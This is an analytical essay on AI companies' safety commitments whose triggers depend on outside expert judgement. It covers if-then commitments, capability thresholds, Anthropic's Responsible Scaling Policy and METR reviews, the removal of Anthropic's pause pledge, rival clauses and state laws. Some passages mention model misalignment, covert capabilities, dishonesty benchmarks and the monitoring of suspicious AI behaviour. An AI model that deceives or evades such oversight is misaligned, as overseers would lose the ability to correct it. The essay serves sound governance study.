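# Safety commitments whose triggers depend on outside expert consensus

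## What these commitments are and why a company would let outsiders decide

AI companies publish promises about what they will do if their systems become dangerous. Nearly all of these promises are conditional, so somebody has to judge whether the condition holds, and that somebody usually works for the company. A few commitments hand the judgement to experts outside it. The condition that obliges a company to act is the commitment's trigger, and a trigger that requires a group of outside experts to agree on a stated question is a consensus trigger. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) might write one like this:

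> If most independent biosecurity experts agree that our model helps novices make a pathogen, we will suspend access.

This clause is an invention, but a useful one to take apart. It has seven parts, and the wording covers only four of them.

| Part | In the example | What a reader cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Does the model help novices make a pathogen? | How much help, and compared with what? A search engine? A textbook? |
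| Expert community: the people whose agreement counts | Independent biosecurity experts | Independent of whom, and who keeps the list |
| Evidence | Missing | Whether the experts see internal test results or only what the public sees |
| Decision rule: the share of experts, or the procedure, needed for a finding | "Most" | Most of those asked, or most of those who answer |
| Determination: the formal finding that the trigger has or has not been met | Missing | Who announces it, and when |
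| Default: what the company may do while the experts have not agreed | Missing; presumably it goes on selling access | Whether it may also release a stronger model in the meantime |
| Action | Suspend access | For which users, for how long, and who can end the suspension |

The default is easy to overlook, but it greatly affects what the company must do. If nobody ever polls the biosecurity experts, there is no determination, and the company can sell access for years without breaking its word. If the clause instead read "we will not release the model until most independent biosecurity experts agree that it does not help novices", the lack of a poll would keep the model off the market, even though the experts would be the same and the question almost the same.

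### If-then commitments

Commitments with consensus triggers are a kind of if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the developer will delay deployment, or even development, until safeguards Y are in place. Holden Karnofsky coined the term in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment. He had worked on the idea the year before with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

Karnofsky's worked example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a model that can coach a malicious person to a substantial chance of building and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. He suggested reading "substantial" as more than 10 percent, and pictured someone with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. Under the "then", the developer may offer the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store the model's weights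 (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model or even keep a copy.

Part of the attraction was that people could accept the same commitment whether they expected such a model within months or never. A consensus trigger reduces that advantage because experts must agree that such a model has arrived, and those who disagreed about the forecast may well interpret the test results differently too.

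Karnofsky's "if" is what companies now call a capability threshold, a described level of AI ability at which a policy calls for stronger safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found such thresholds in nine of the twelve company policies it compared. A couple of companies rely heavily on benchmark scores, but most thresholds are described in words. One of OpenAI's thresholds, for example, is met if a model gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. Two competent people could look at the same results and disagree about whether the assistance was "meaningful".

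Evaluations are tests of how close a model is to a threshold. In an ideal test for the pathogen question, one group of novices would try to make a weapon with the model's help, another would try with only textbooks and a search engine, and researchers would count the successes in each group. Nobody can run that test, but the Carnegie Endowment essay lists some substitutes. Researchers can set laboratory tasks using an organism that does not spread between people, or have a human expert play the part of the AI over a chat channel. When Karnofsky wrote the essay, they most often just asked the model questions about chemistry and biology.

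These easy tests are mainly useful for ruling danger out. A model that does badly on them is probably some way from the threshold, although better prompting or further training may bring out abilities that the testers missed. A good score doesn't show whether the model could coach a novice through months of laboratory work, so somebody has to judge that, and it matters a great deal who does.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks are acceptably low. Developers often use one after a capability evaluation has shown that a model can do something dangerous, to argue that releasing it is still acceptable. Microsoft's policy, as METR quotes it, calls for something close to a safety case. Anyone recommending deployment has to argue that safeguards have reduced the model's risk to low or medium, that its marginal benefits outweigh the remaining risk, and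 that Microsoft can deploy it in a secure and trustworthy manner. Judging all this would be a much broader job for outside experts than answering the question about novices and pathogens, partly because biologists have no special standing to weigh the benefits of a chatbot.

### The Seoul commitments

The first policy of this kind appeared in September 2023, and for some months only a handful of companies had one. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), each would publish a framework setting the thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable and, in the extreme, would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if safeguards could not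 keep the risks below them. Four more companies joined later, and by METR's count twelve had published policies by December 2025.

*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), archived by AGORA, leaves the final judgment about risk to the companies that signed it. They set their thresholds "with input from trusted actors", including their home governments as appropriate. They then assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and they proceed only if "they assess" that the remaining risk stays below it. They should consider the results of outside evaluations "as appropriate". Under the eighth paragraph, each company explains how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing its risks and its adherence to its own framework, so a company could apparently give outsiders no part in this and still comply.

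Yoshua Bengio, the AI researcher who led the international scientific report on AI safety, welcomed the pledges in the UK government's announcement. He added that regulation would "obviously" have to accompany them.

### Who has the final word

Triggers in AI commitments fall into four kinds, according to who decides that the condition holds:

- The company alone. At Microsoft, executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on deployment; at Cohere, a Canadian developer, the chief scientist does.
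- The company after outside advice. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group "may opt" to get independent expert opinion, which then forms one part of the evidence before it.
- A named panel. OpenAI and Microsoft agreed in October 2025 that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached artificial general intelligence.
- A diffuse community with no roll of members. A statement organised by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, to stay in force until there is strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and keep control.

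Only the judgment of an expert panel or of the wider expert community can serve as a true consensus trigger, because a company that just takes advice can consult every expert in the field and still ignore them.

Triggers that depend on agreement among a diffuse community of outside experts are common in public statements about AI but rare in binding company policy. METR quotes accountability provisions from all twelve policies, and none of these provisions makes the company's duty depend on outside experts agreeing. Magic, which builds coding models, comes a little closer than most because it may raise one of its thresholds if "public evidence" emerges that more capable models are safe. But Magic's board has to approve the change, and outside advisers only give input.

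Companies avoid such wording because their lawyers could not work out from it the day a duty begins or ends. In the superintelligence statement, the question is reasonably clear and the default is very clear, since the ban stays until the experts agree. But the statement does not specify which experts count, how to decide whether they agree, or who announces the result. These omissions hardly matter in a petition. The Future of Life Institute wanted to publicize how many experts and public figures oppose a rush to superintelligence, and its statement has drawn more than 71,000 signatures.

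Embedded evaluators, the main novelty of autumn 2026, still have an advisory role. They are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access inside an AI company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic, the company he runs, to admitting teams of them to verify that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess whether its models and training processes are sound. He does not list the power to stop a release among their functions. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called it a "great idea" and promised to do the same.

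OpenAI signed up four outside assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice but judged that the assessors received less than the employee-level access Altman had promised.

The White House accord of 29 September also leaves the decision with the companies. It is voluntary and includes independent audits, and President Trump plans a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Zachary Basu, in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026), summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Apollo Research, a firm that wants to do embedded evaluations, warns in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that they "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence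 on actual decisions.

### The case for outside judgement

A company that judges whether its own models have crossed a safety threshold has a conflict of interest. It loses sales and perhaps its lead if it finds that they have, while most of the risk of carrying on falls on other people. Large sums are at stake. In September 2026, ABC News reported, Anthropic and OpenAI were both heading for potentially record stock market flotations, though OpenAI had postponed its own beyond that year. Because the tests leave room for interpretation, even an honest team that wants to release a model will tend to favor the reassuring reading. Although Karnofsky was trying to persuade companies to adopt if-then commitments, he wrote in the Carnegie Endowment essay that voluntary promises would not, in the long run, stop them from racing toward large commercial opportunities.

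Outside judgement also makes the promise easier to believe. If only the company decides, the public cannot tell whether no model has reached the threshold or the company has quietly reinterpreted it. The public can see the company break its word if it carries on after a panel announces that the threshold has been reached. Amodei makes a more modest version of this argument for embedded evaluators, calling them the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. He compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's own employees. This makes the AI arrangement look somewhat stronger than it is, because bank supervisors have a regulator behind them.

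Competition gives a company another reason to let outsiders decide. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier developers in July 2026, asks the US government to support international work on ways to pace automated AI development. It describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down by itself. If one company privately concludes that its model is too dangerous and stops, it alone bears the losses, and its competitors have strong reasons to call the finding overcautious or suspect that it is marketing. If five companies had written the same panel and the same question into their policies, one determination would bind all five on the same day, and none would have to trust another's finding.

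This is probably the best reason for a company to let outsiders decide, but it is also the most hypothetical, because it applies only once the company's rivals sign too. Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and will need government support.

### The case against

Outside judgement is slow. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, likens political institutions to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who needs a full day to say hello. An expert panel should be faster than a legislature, but the more convincing evaluations take time whoever runs them, since laboratory trials need volunteers to spend weeks or months at the bench. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) also points out that some of the worst risks can arise while a company is using a model internally, often long before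 release. Experts who first see the model when customers do could reach the right answer too late for it to help. A company's own safety staff could, at least in principle, shut the model off the day they found a problem.

Much of the evidence is secret, and some of it has to be. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company withholds some information because it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, because it is commercially sensitive. A diffuse community therefore has to judge without the best evidence. A few evaluators with inside access can see far more, but then everyone else has to trust their summary.

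METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about the judgments behind such a summary. METR's staff set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies. They sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the core assessment. METR stands by its conclusions and asks for clearer standards on what companies must disclose to assessors and to the public.

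More judges would help with trust. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, asks companies to bring in several evaluation organisations and let them make their disagreements public. This is good scientific practice, but under a consensus trigger like the invented one above, it would also give the company a strong reason to carry on, because evaluators who disagree in public have not reached consensus.

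The last objection is that relying on outside experts makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for a bad decision. When Cohere's chief scientist approves a model that turns out to be dangerous, everyone knows who made the decision. A panel member who votes the wrong way has much less to lose, and when the trigger depends on a diffuse community, no individual makes the decision. The company can also say that the experts had not agreed. California's SB 53, in the passages that METR quotes, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with their own safety frameworks, and to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company could presumably include a consensus trigger in its framework. It would then be accountable for following the experts' finding, but nobody would be accountable for the finding itself.

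## Dangerous capabilities: who decides under current company policies

At Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, the company's own people decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold. The policies differ mainly in who those people are and how much the company shows outsiders. The table compares Anthropic's July 2026 policy with the 2025 versions of the other four.

| Policy | Who finds that a threshold is crossed | What outsiders may see and say | Can outsiders alone set off a duty? |
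|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, working from a report by internal experts | Formal reviewers see a nearly unredacted report and publish their criticism, minus confidential details | Only a duty to hold an outside review, if the company's trustees ask for one |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | OpenAI's leadership, advised by its Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | Outside testing and expert opinion when OpenAI thinks the case warrants it | No |
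| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3 (September 2025) | Internal governance councils | Outside input at Google's discretion; Google aims to tell governments about serious unmitigated risks | No |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework (2025) | Senior decision-makers, after an internal review | Outside experts help Meta to work out possible threats | No |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework (August 2025) | xAI, largely from benchmark scores | Outside testing at xAI's discretion | No |

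When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group consults an outside expert, the expert advises the group, the group advises OpenAI's leaders, and the leaders can reject that advice.

xAI's approach leaves less to judgment on the day. One of its criteria for releasing a model is a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, a public benchmark that tests whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with access to the model can run a public benchmark, so outsiders could catch xAI releasing a model that had failed, and they would not need to reach a consensus about anything. But xAI chose both the test and the pass mark, and a model that lies 49 percent of the time passes.

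### From draft to decision at Anthropic

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report describes what the company's models can do, which safeguards are in place, whether Anthropic believes it has crossed any threshold, and why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. The report covers every public model, as well as internal models that Anthropic judges significantly riskier than those in earlier reports. At a minimum, these internal models include any that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

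These reports rely heavily on judgment. The August edition of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its case about misalignment (models acting on goals their developers did not intend) on eight numbered claims. One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Another is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely", though one of the arguments for that claim supports only "somewhat unlikely". Anthropic also had its own model, Claude, review the assessment and included the review.

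The decision goes through four steps:

1. Anthropic's experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other staff criticise the draft, looking for weak methods and missing evidence. Anthropic will "usually also" ask trusted outsiders for comments.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans for training or release can go ahead.
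4. They send their decision, the report and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic who choose some of its directors.

So the board and the trustees normally learn of a decision after two people have made it. But both must explicitly approve the report if a major reason for going ahead is what Anthropic calls marginal risk, the argument that its own models add relatively little to the dangers that other companies' models already create.

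An extra check makes sense here, since every developer can make the same argument about every other developer. But the Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes judgment calls about interpreting the policy, would decide whether the comparison played a "major role" or just appeared in the report. An officer who thought the rest of the case was strong enough could leave the decision to the usual two people.

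### When outsiders must review the report

Anthropic must get an outside review only when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. Redactions are significant if someone who read only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agreed with the conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board and the trustees can each make that finding. At least 200 employees see the unredacted report and can complain if the public version leaves out too much.

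The trustees can therefore establish half of this trigger against management's wishes, but the company decides the other half. A heavily redacted report on a model that could help make a novel biological weapon would need no outside review as long as Anthropic judged that the model fell short of automating research.

Anthropic added a second route in April 2026. The trustees can request an outside review of all or part of any Risk Report, and the company must then arrange it. This is the closest thing in the policy to a duty that people outside management can trigger, although the duty is only to have a review. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the trustees had not used this power for the August report, and he thought they should at minimum do so next time.

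Anthropic chooses the reviewers after consulting the board, and the trustees must approve the choice. Reviewers need experience with evaluations of dangerous capabilities, including the ways such evaluations mislead. They should have reasons to be candid, which rules out a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on being hired by Anthropic and similar companies. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their superiors can't hold a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their superiors also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone who works there.

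These rules are fairly strict, and stricter than the independence requirement in many of the proposals for expert panels. But the company still draws up the list, and a trustee who doubts a name on it can only reject it.

The reviewers receive the report within a week of the board and trustees getting it, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have already approved the report, so the review can arrive about five weeks after their decision. Anthropic will "try to work toward" having the review finished before the board and trustees consider the report, and may require this later.

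The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound. They list their disagreements, recommend ways to reduce risk and judge whether the redactions were reasonable. They must protect confidential information but can otherwise publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic hopes their judgments will "carry significant weight" with the public and its own staff, but the policy does not require it to reply to the reviewers or withdraw a model if they conclude that the model is too dangerous to release.

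### What outside review has looked like so far

METR reviewed Anthropic's work several times in 2026, mostly on weaker terms than a formal review. Its most critical assessment came in May and covered the part of the February Risk Report on automated research (METR, 2026). Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this claim. The report relied partly on a survey about how the model was being used inside the company, but the survey had a small sample and coarse questions, and Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no".

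METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because other evidence had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own evaluations, and it expected Anthropic to revise the public report. That is a good outcome for an advisory review, but timing matters, because the model had been on sale for months before outsiders could settle whether the argument for its safety was sound.

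Anthropic has also had a say over what METR publishes. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from the company, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also had ten business days of access to run a few tests of its own. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic had the chance to edit it, and METR approved the result.

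Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it. Anthropic did neither, and the three METR researchers changed none of their conclusions. Still, an unused veto can affect a review, because the reviewers know about it while they write.

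METR got far more access for its study of how quickly AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, but could share much less of what it saw. METR could freely state its highest-level conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a respectable reason, particularly when the worry is that AI development is going too fast. But the redactions meant that other experts could not check METR's reading of the evidence, and METR warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

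### A threshold that is hard to define

The automated-research threshold is the most important in Anthropic's policy because it determines which models count as highly capable. Anthropic has had great difficulty defining it. Until February 2026, the policy had two thresholds, one for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher and a higher one for a model that could dramatically accelerate progress. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced them with a single test of whether a model could compress two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

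Anthropic reworded this in April, describing the changes as mostly clarifications but acknowledging "some substantive changes", and again in July. Under the July wording there are two ways to meet the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", for which all of these must hold:

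- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the normal rate. It makes the comparison both with the rate that it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest rate that it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models.
- It is plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or more computing power.
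- If the trend continues, even greater acceleration seems likely.

Because progress in AI compounds, "double" the rate of progress does not mean double the yearly gain. Anthropic's example starts with a year in which computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold total gain. Two such years give 9 × 9, or 81, so doubling the rate means roughly an 81-fold gain in one year, not an 18-fold gain. Doubling researchers' productivity is different again, since twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

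The main question behind the July revision was what to do if AI is driving research but overall progress isn't speeding up. Suppose the fastest pace without AI was ninefold progress a year. Once the easy discoveries run out, researchers would manage only threefold on their own, but AI brings them back to ninefold. Two years of threefold progress equal one year of ninefold progress, so AI has doubled the pace people could now achieve alone. But the pace is no higher than it used to be, so Anthropic would not consider the threshold crossed. It reasons that such a trend might well continue without accelerating further, while the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic, self-reinforcing improvement.

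That choice is defensible, but an outside panel might have chosen differently, since a company in which AI does half the effective research may already be hard for humans to supervise. Anthropic concedes in the July changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The new wording took effect on 8 July, and a borderline case arose within a week. Anthropic's public Risk Report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to readers.

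METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic still leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it.

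Most of the experts with the best access leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed, but they regarded a crossing as plausible. Under a consensus trigger that required only a simple majority, the threshold would have counted as uncrossed. If the trigger had instead required experts to rule out a crossing, the same opinions might well have led to the opposite conclusion. The company wrote the definition, measured itself against it and reported the result, which is awkward even if it did all three in good faith.

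### Met in a prospectus

In November, Anthropic declared in the prospectus for its stock market flotation that the threshold had been met. Zinner traced the wording through successive versions of the document. On 26 October Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had already occurred. On 10 November it disclosed that it had determined the threshold was met, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

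The day before, Anthropic had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true. One concerned a single model and the other the direction of the whole company. The July wording also covers acceleration that Anthropic expects as well as what it observes.

Allowing expectations helps because by the time faster progress shows up in benchmark results, the research behind it is over, and any safeguard that waits for those results comes late. But it also makes the finding much harder for outsiders to check. METR listed forecasts for future models among the material it could not communicate because of Anthropic's redactions, and the prospectus did not specify which models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

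The finding also fits badly with the rule on outside review, which applies to a Risk Report covering a model that Anthropic concludes "crosses the threshold". In November Anthropic concluded that the threshold was met but named no existing model that crossed it. On a strict reading, the company could have passed its most important threshold without making outside review compulsory. Anthropic's overview of its plans for the threshold does list review by at least one "disinterested external party", with no condition about redactions, but according to a footnote the overview only summarises commitments made elsewhere. Anthropic seems unlikely to use this gap, since it has already given METR unusual access, but a future management might be less generous with access.

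### What Anthropic must do at the threshold

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop anything. Apart from a few commitments that depend on what its competitors do, it has to carry out a programme of work:

- ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers;
- central logs of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or by other AI systems;
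- systematic assessments of how its models behave, including attempts to fool its own auditing methods;
- internal testing that finds more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do;
- Risk Reports on the progress of all this.

Anthropic also says that, at this point, every developer in the industry should make a strong argument that neither teams backed by a leading state nor malicious insiders, including the chief executive, could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not promise to meet this standard on its own. In the prospectus, it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the threshold.

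### The end of the pause commitment

In earlier versions of its policy, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that would keep the risks acceptable, and to pause if a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic removed this promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, who had made the case for if-then commitments in a 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, led the work on that version.

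Anthropic argued that the overall danger depends on every developer. If one paused while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. This situation had not arisen yet, but Anthropic considered it likely enough to prepare for.

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the other reason was that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to find that it had crossed a threshold. Crossing one could mean very expensive safeguards or a halt to the business.

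Williams and Freund, who wrote for the research organisation GovAI, disliked the change at first. They made several criticisms:

- Without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, and a real pause would have been a credible alarm. A Risk Report which concludes that the risk is unacceptable but justifies deployment anyway would get much less attention.
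- Many people had understood the promise as binding, and Anthropic had not corrected them. They now have less reason to believe its new promises.
- Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and might cite the change as an excuse to weaken them, without adding anything in return.
- If collective action is the problem, Anthropic should be pushing harder for regulation.
- Anthropic could have kept more commitments that don't depend on anyone else, such as minimum spending on safety or board approval for the most capable models.

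Williams and Freund nevertheless cautiously favored the change. The old promise was weaker than it looked, because an escape clause let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same threshold without equivalent ones. They doubted that the company would ever have paused, and they preferred an open admission to a promise that it would break or evade by arguing that it added little to the danger. Anthropic also kept the safeguards it had adopted as a precaution in May 2025, and its new Risk Reports cover models that it uses only internally.

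The point about incentives is the strongest part of Anthropic's case, but it bears on who should judge at least as much as on what should follow. A company will be reluctant to find against itself when the finding would seriously harm its business. Anthropic fixed this by removing the pause that such a finding would have triggered. It could instead have kept the pause and left the finding to someone the pause would not harm, as a consensus trigger does. Events since February are at least consistent with Anthropic's account of its own incentives. Nine months after removing the pause, it declared the threshold met based on a forecast. It probably would not have volunteered that in a prospectus if the next step had been to stop training models.

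Then, on 30 November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that the pause was meant to let safety and security measures keep up. The current policy allows for this, since Anthropic writes there that it would "strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment requires it.

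Anthropic's chief executive made the announcement in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He still considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He describes the company's recent actions as first steps that it hopes to formalize over time. When Anthropic updated its policy page two days later, it still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

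The November pause may well do more for safety than the old commitment did. But nobody outside Anthropic could have required it, and the published policy gives outsiders no way to prevent the company from ending it.

### What the law adds

Anthropic calls its policy voluntary, and in most respects it is. Several American laws nevertheless give published safety policies some force.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies most heavily to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million each time one of these developers fails to publish or follow its safety framework. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about compliance with the framework, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. A million dollars is very little to a company of this size,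 and a state lawsuit for breaking its own safety policy would probably hurt it more than the fine.

The legal duty to comply depends on which document counts as the framework. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations. The duty may therefore not cover a promise that appears only in the Responsible Scaling Policy, although a false statement about that promise could still be illegal. A company that wanted to make a consensus trigger legally enforceable would have to include it in the legal document, which its lawyers would presumably advise against.

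New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers above the same revenue threshold must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours; California allows 15 days. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million.

Illinois goes further on outside scrutiny. Its law, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028 and should make it harder for a company to skip steps in its own procedure, but an audit of compliance is a poor substitute for an independent judgment about danger. If a framework lets the chief executive decide, and the chief executive follows the procedure, the company has complied even if most outside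 experts think the decision was wrong. Anthropic already commissions a yearly outside review of this sort, which its policy limits to procedure.

Federal consumer-protection law bans deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission treats a claim as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their choices. In October 2026, the commission confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic and OpenAI under its consumer-protection powers, according to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*).

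This law works best against false claims about the present, such as a company advertising tests that it never ran. It is harder to apply to a conditional promise about the future. The commission would probably have to show both that the company never meant to keep the promise, or kept advertising it after deciding not to keep it, and that customers cared about it. Customer concern may be hard to show, because people who buy the product for everyday office work have probably not read the clause about novel pathogens.

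Investors may be better placed than customers, because US securities law lets them sue over material misstatements in a prospectus, and Anthropic's statements about its threshold are now in one. This may be partly why the finding first appeared in the prospectus. But the law protects people who lose money on the shares, and an investor could make a lot of money from a model that should never have been released.

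### Changing the policy before the trigger is met

A company can generally amend its policy before the trigger is met, even if it does so because it expects the trigger to be met soon. Under SB 53, a large developer can make a material change to its framework without anyone's permission, but it must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. A later amendment should not erase a breach of the old version, but a company that changed the text even a day before it would have been in breach probably committed none.

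Consumer-protection law may limit a company's freedom to loosen its safety commitments. In 2004 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against Gateway Learning, the seller of Hooked on Phonics. The company had loosened its privacy policy and applied the new terms to data it had collected under the old ones. A customer who bought a long contract because of a specific safety promise might make a similar argument. The public bears most of the risk from a dangerous model, but it would find that argument much harder to make because it gave nothing in return for the promise.

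Anthropic's amendment rules are somewhat stricter than California's. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the trustees. The company must publish the new text and a record of the differences by the day the change takes effect, but there is no notice period. Anthropic needs the trustees' approval to appoint an outside reviewer, but the trustees have no vote on whether to keep the outside review requirement.

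If Anthropic had a consensus trigger in this policy, its board could lawfully remove the trigger while the experts were still deliberating, as long as the board consulted the trustees and published the change. The company has shown no sign of wanting to do this, and several of its 2026 amendments strengthened outside review. But it amends the policy often, and five versions took effect between 24 February and 8 July, about one every five weeks. Its outside reviewers get roughly that long to read and comment on a single report.

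## Trustworthy rivals: commitments that depend on what competitors do

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause in February 2026, but it kept some narrower promises to delay dangerous models. Whether these apply depends on what its competitors are doing. A rival clause is a commitment that depends on the conduct or trustworthiness of competitors. Appendix A of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains three. OpenAI has one in its Charter, a statement of principles from 2018, and another in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework.

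| Clause | What must be true of the rivals | What the company then does | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | A "value-aligned, safety-conscious" project is close to building AGI first | Stops competing and helps | Not specified; presumably OpenAI |
| Anthropic, in the lead | No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delays until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead | Anthropic |
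| Anthropic, strong measures elsewhere | Every competitor at or near that level can make such an argument | Matches or exceeds their safety, delaying if necessary | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, general improvement | One competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | Makes a significant effort to match it, but need not delay | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | One competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | May lower its own safeguards | OpenAI |

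So each company judges its own competitors, even though it knows fairly little about what goes on inside them and often stands to gain from reaching a particular conclusion.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI wrote in its Charter that it feared the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) could become a race without time for safety precautions. The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, the company would "stop competing with and start assisting" it. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

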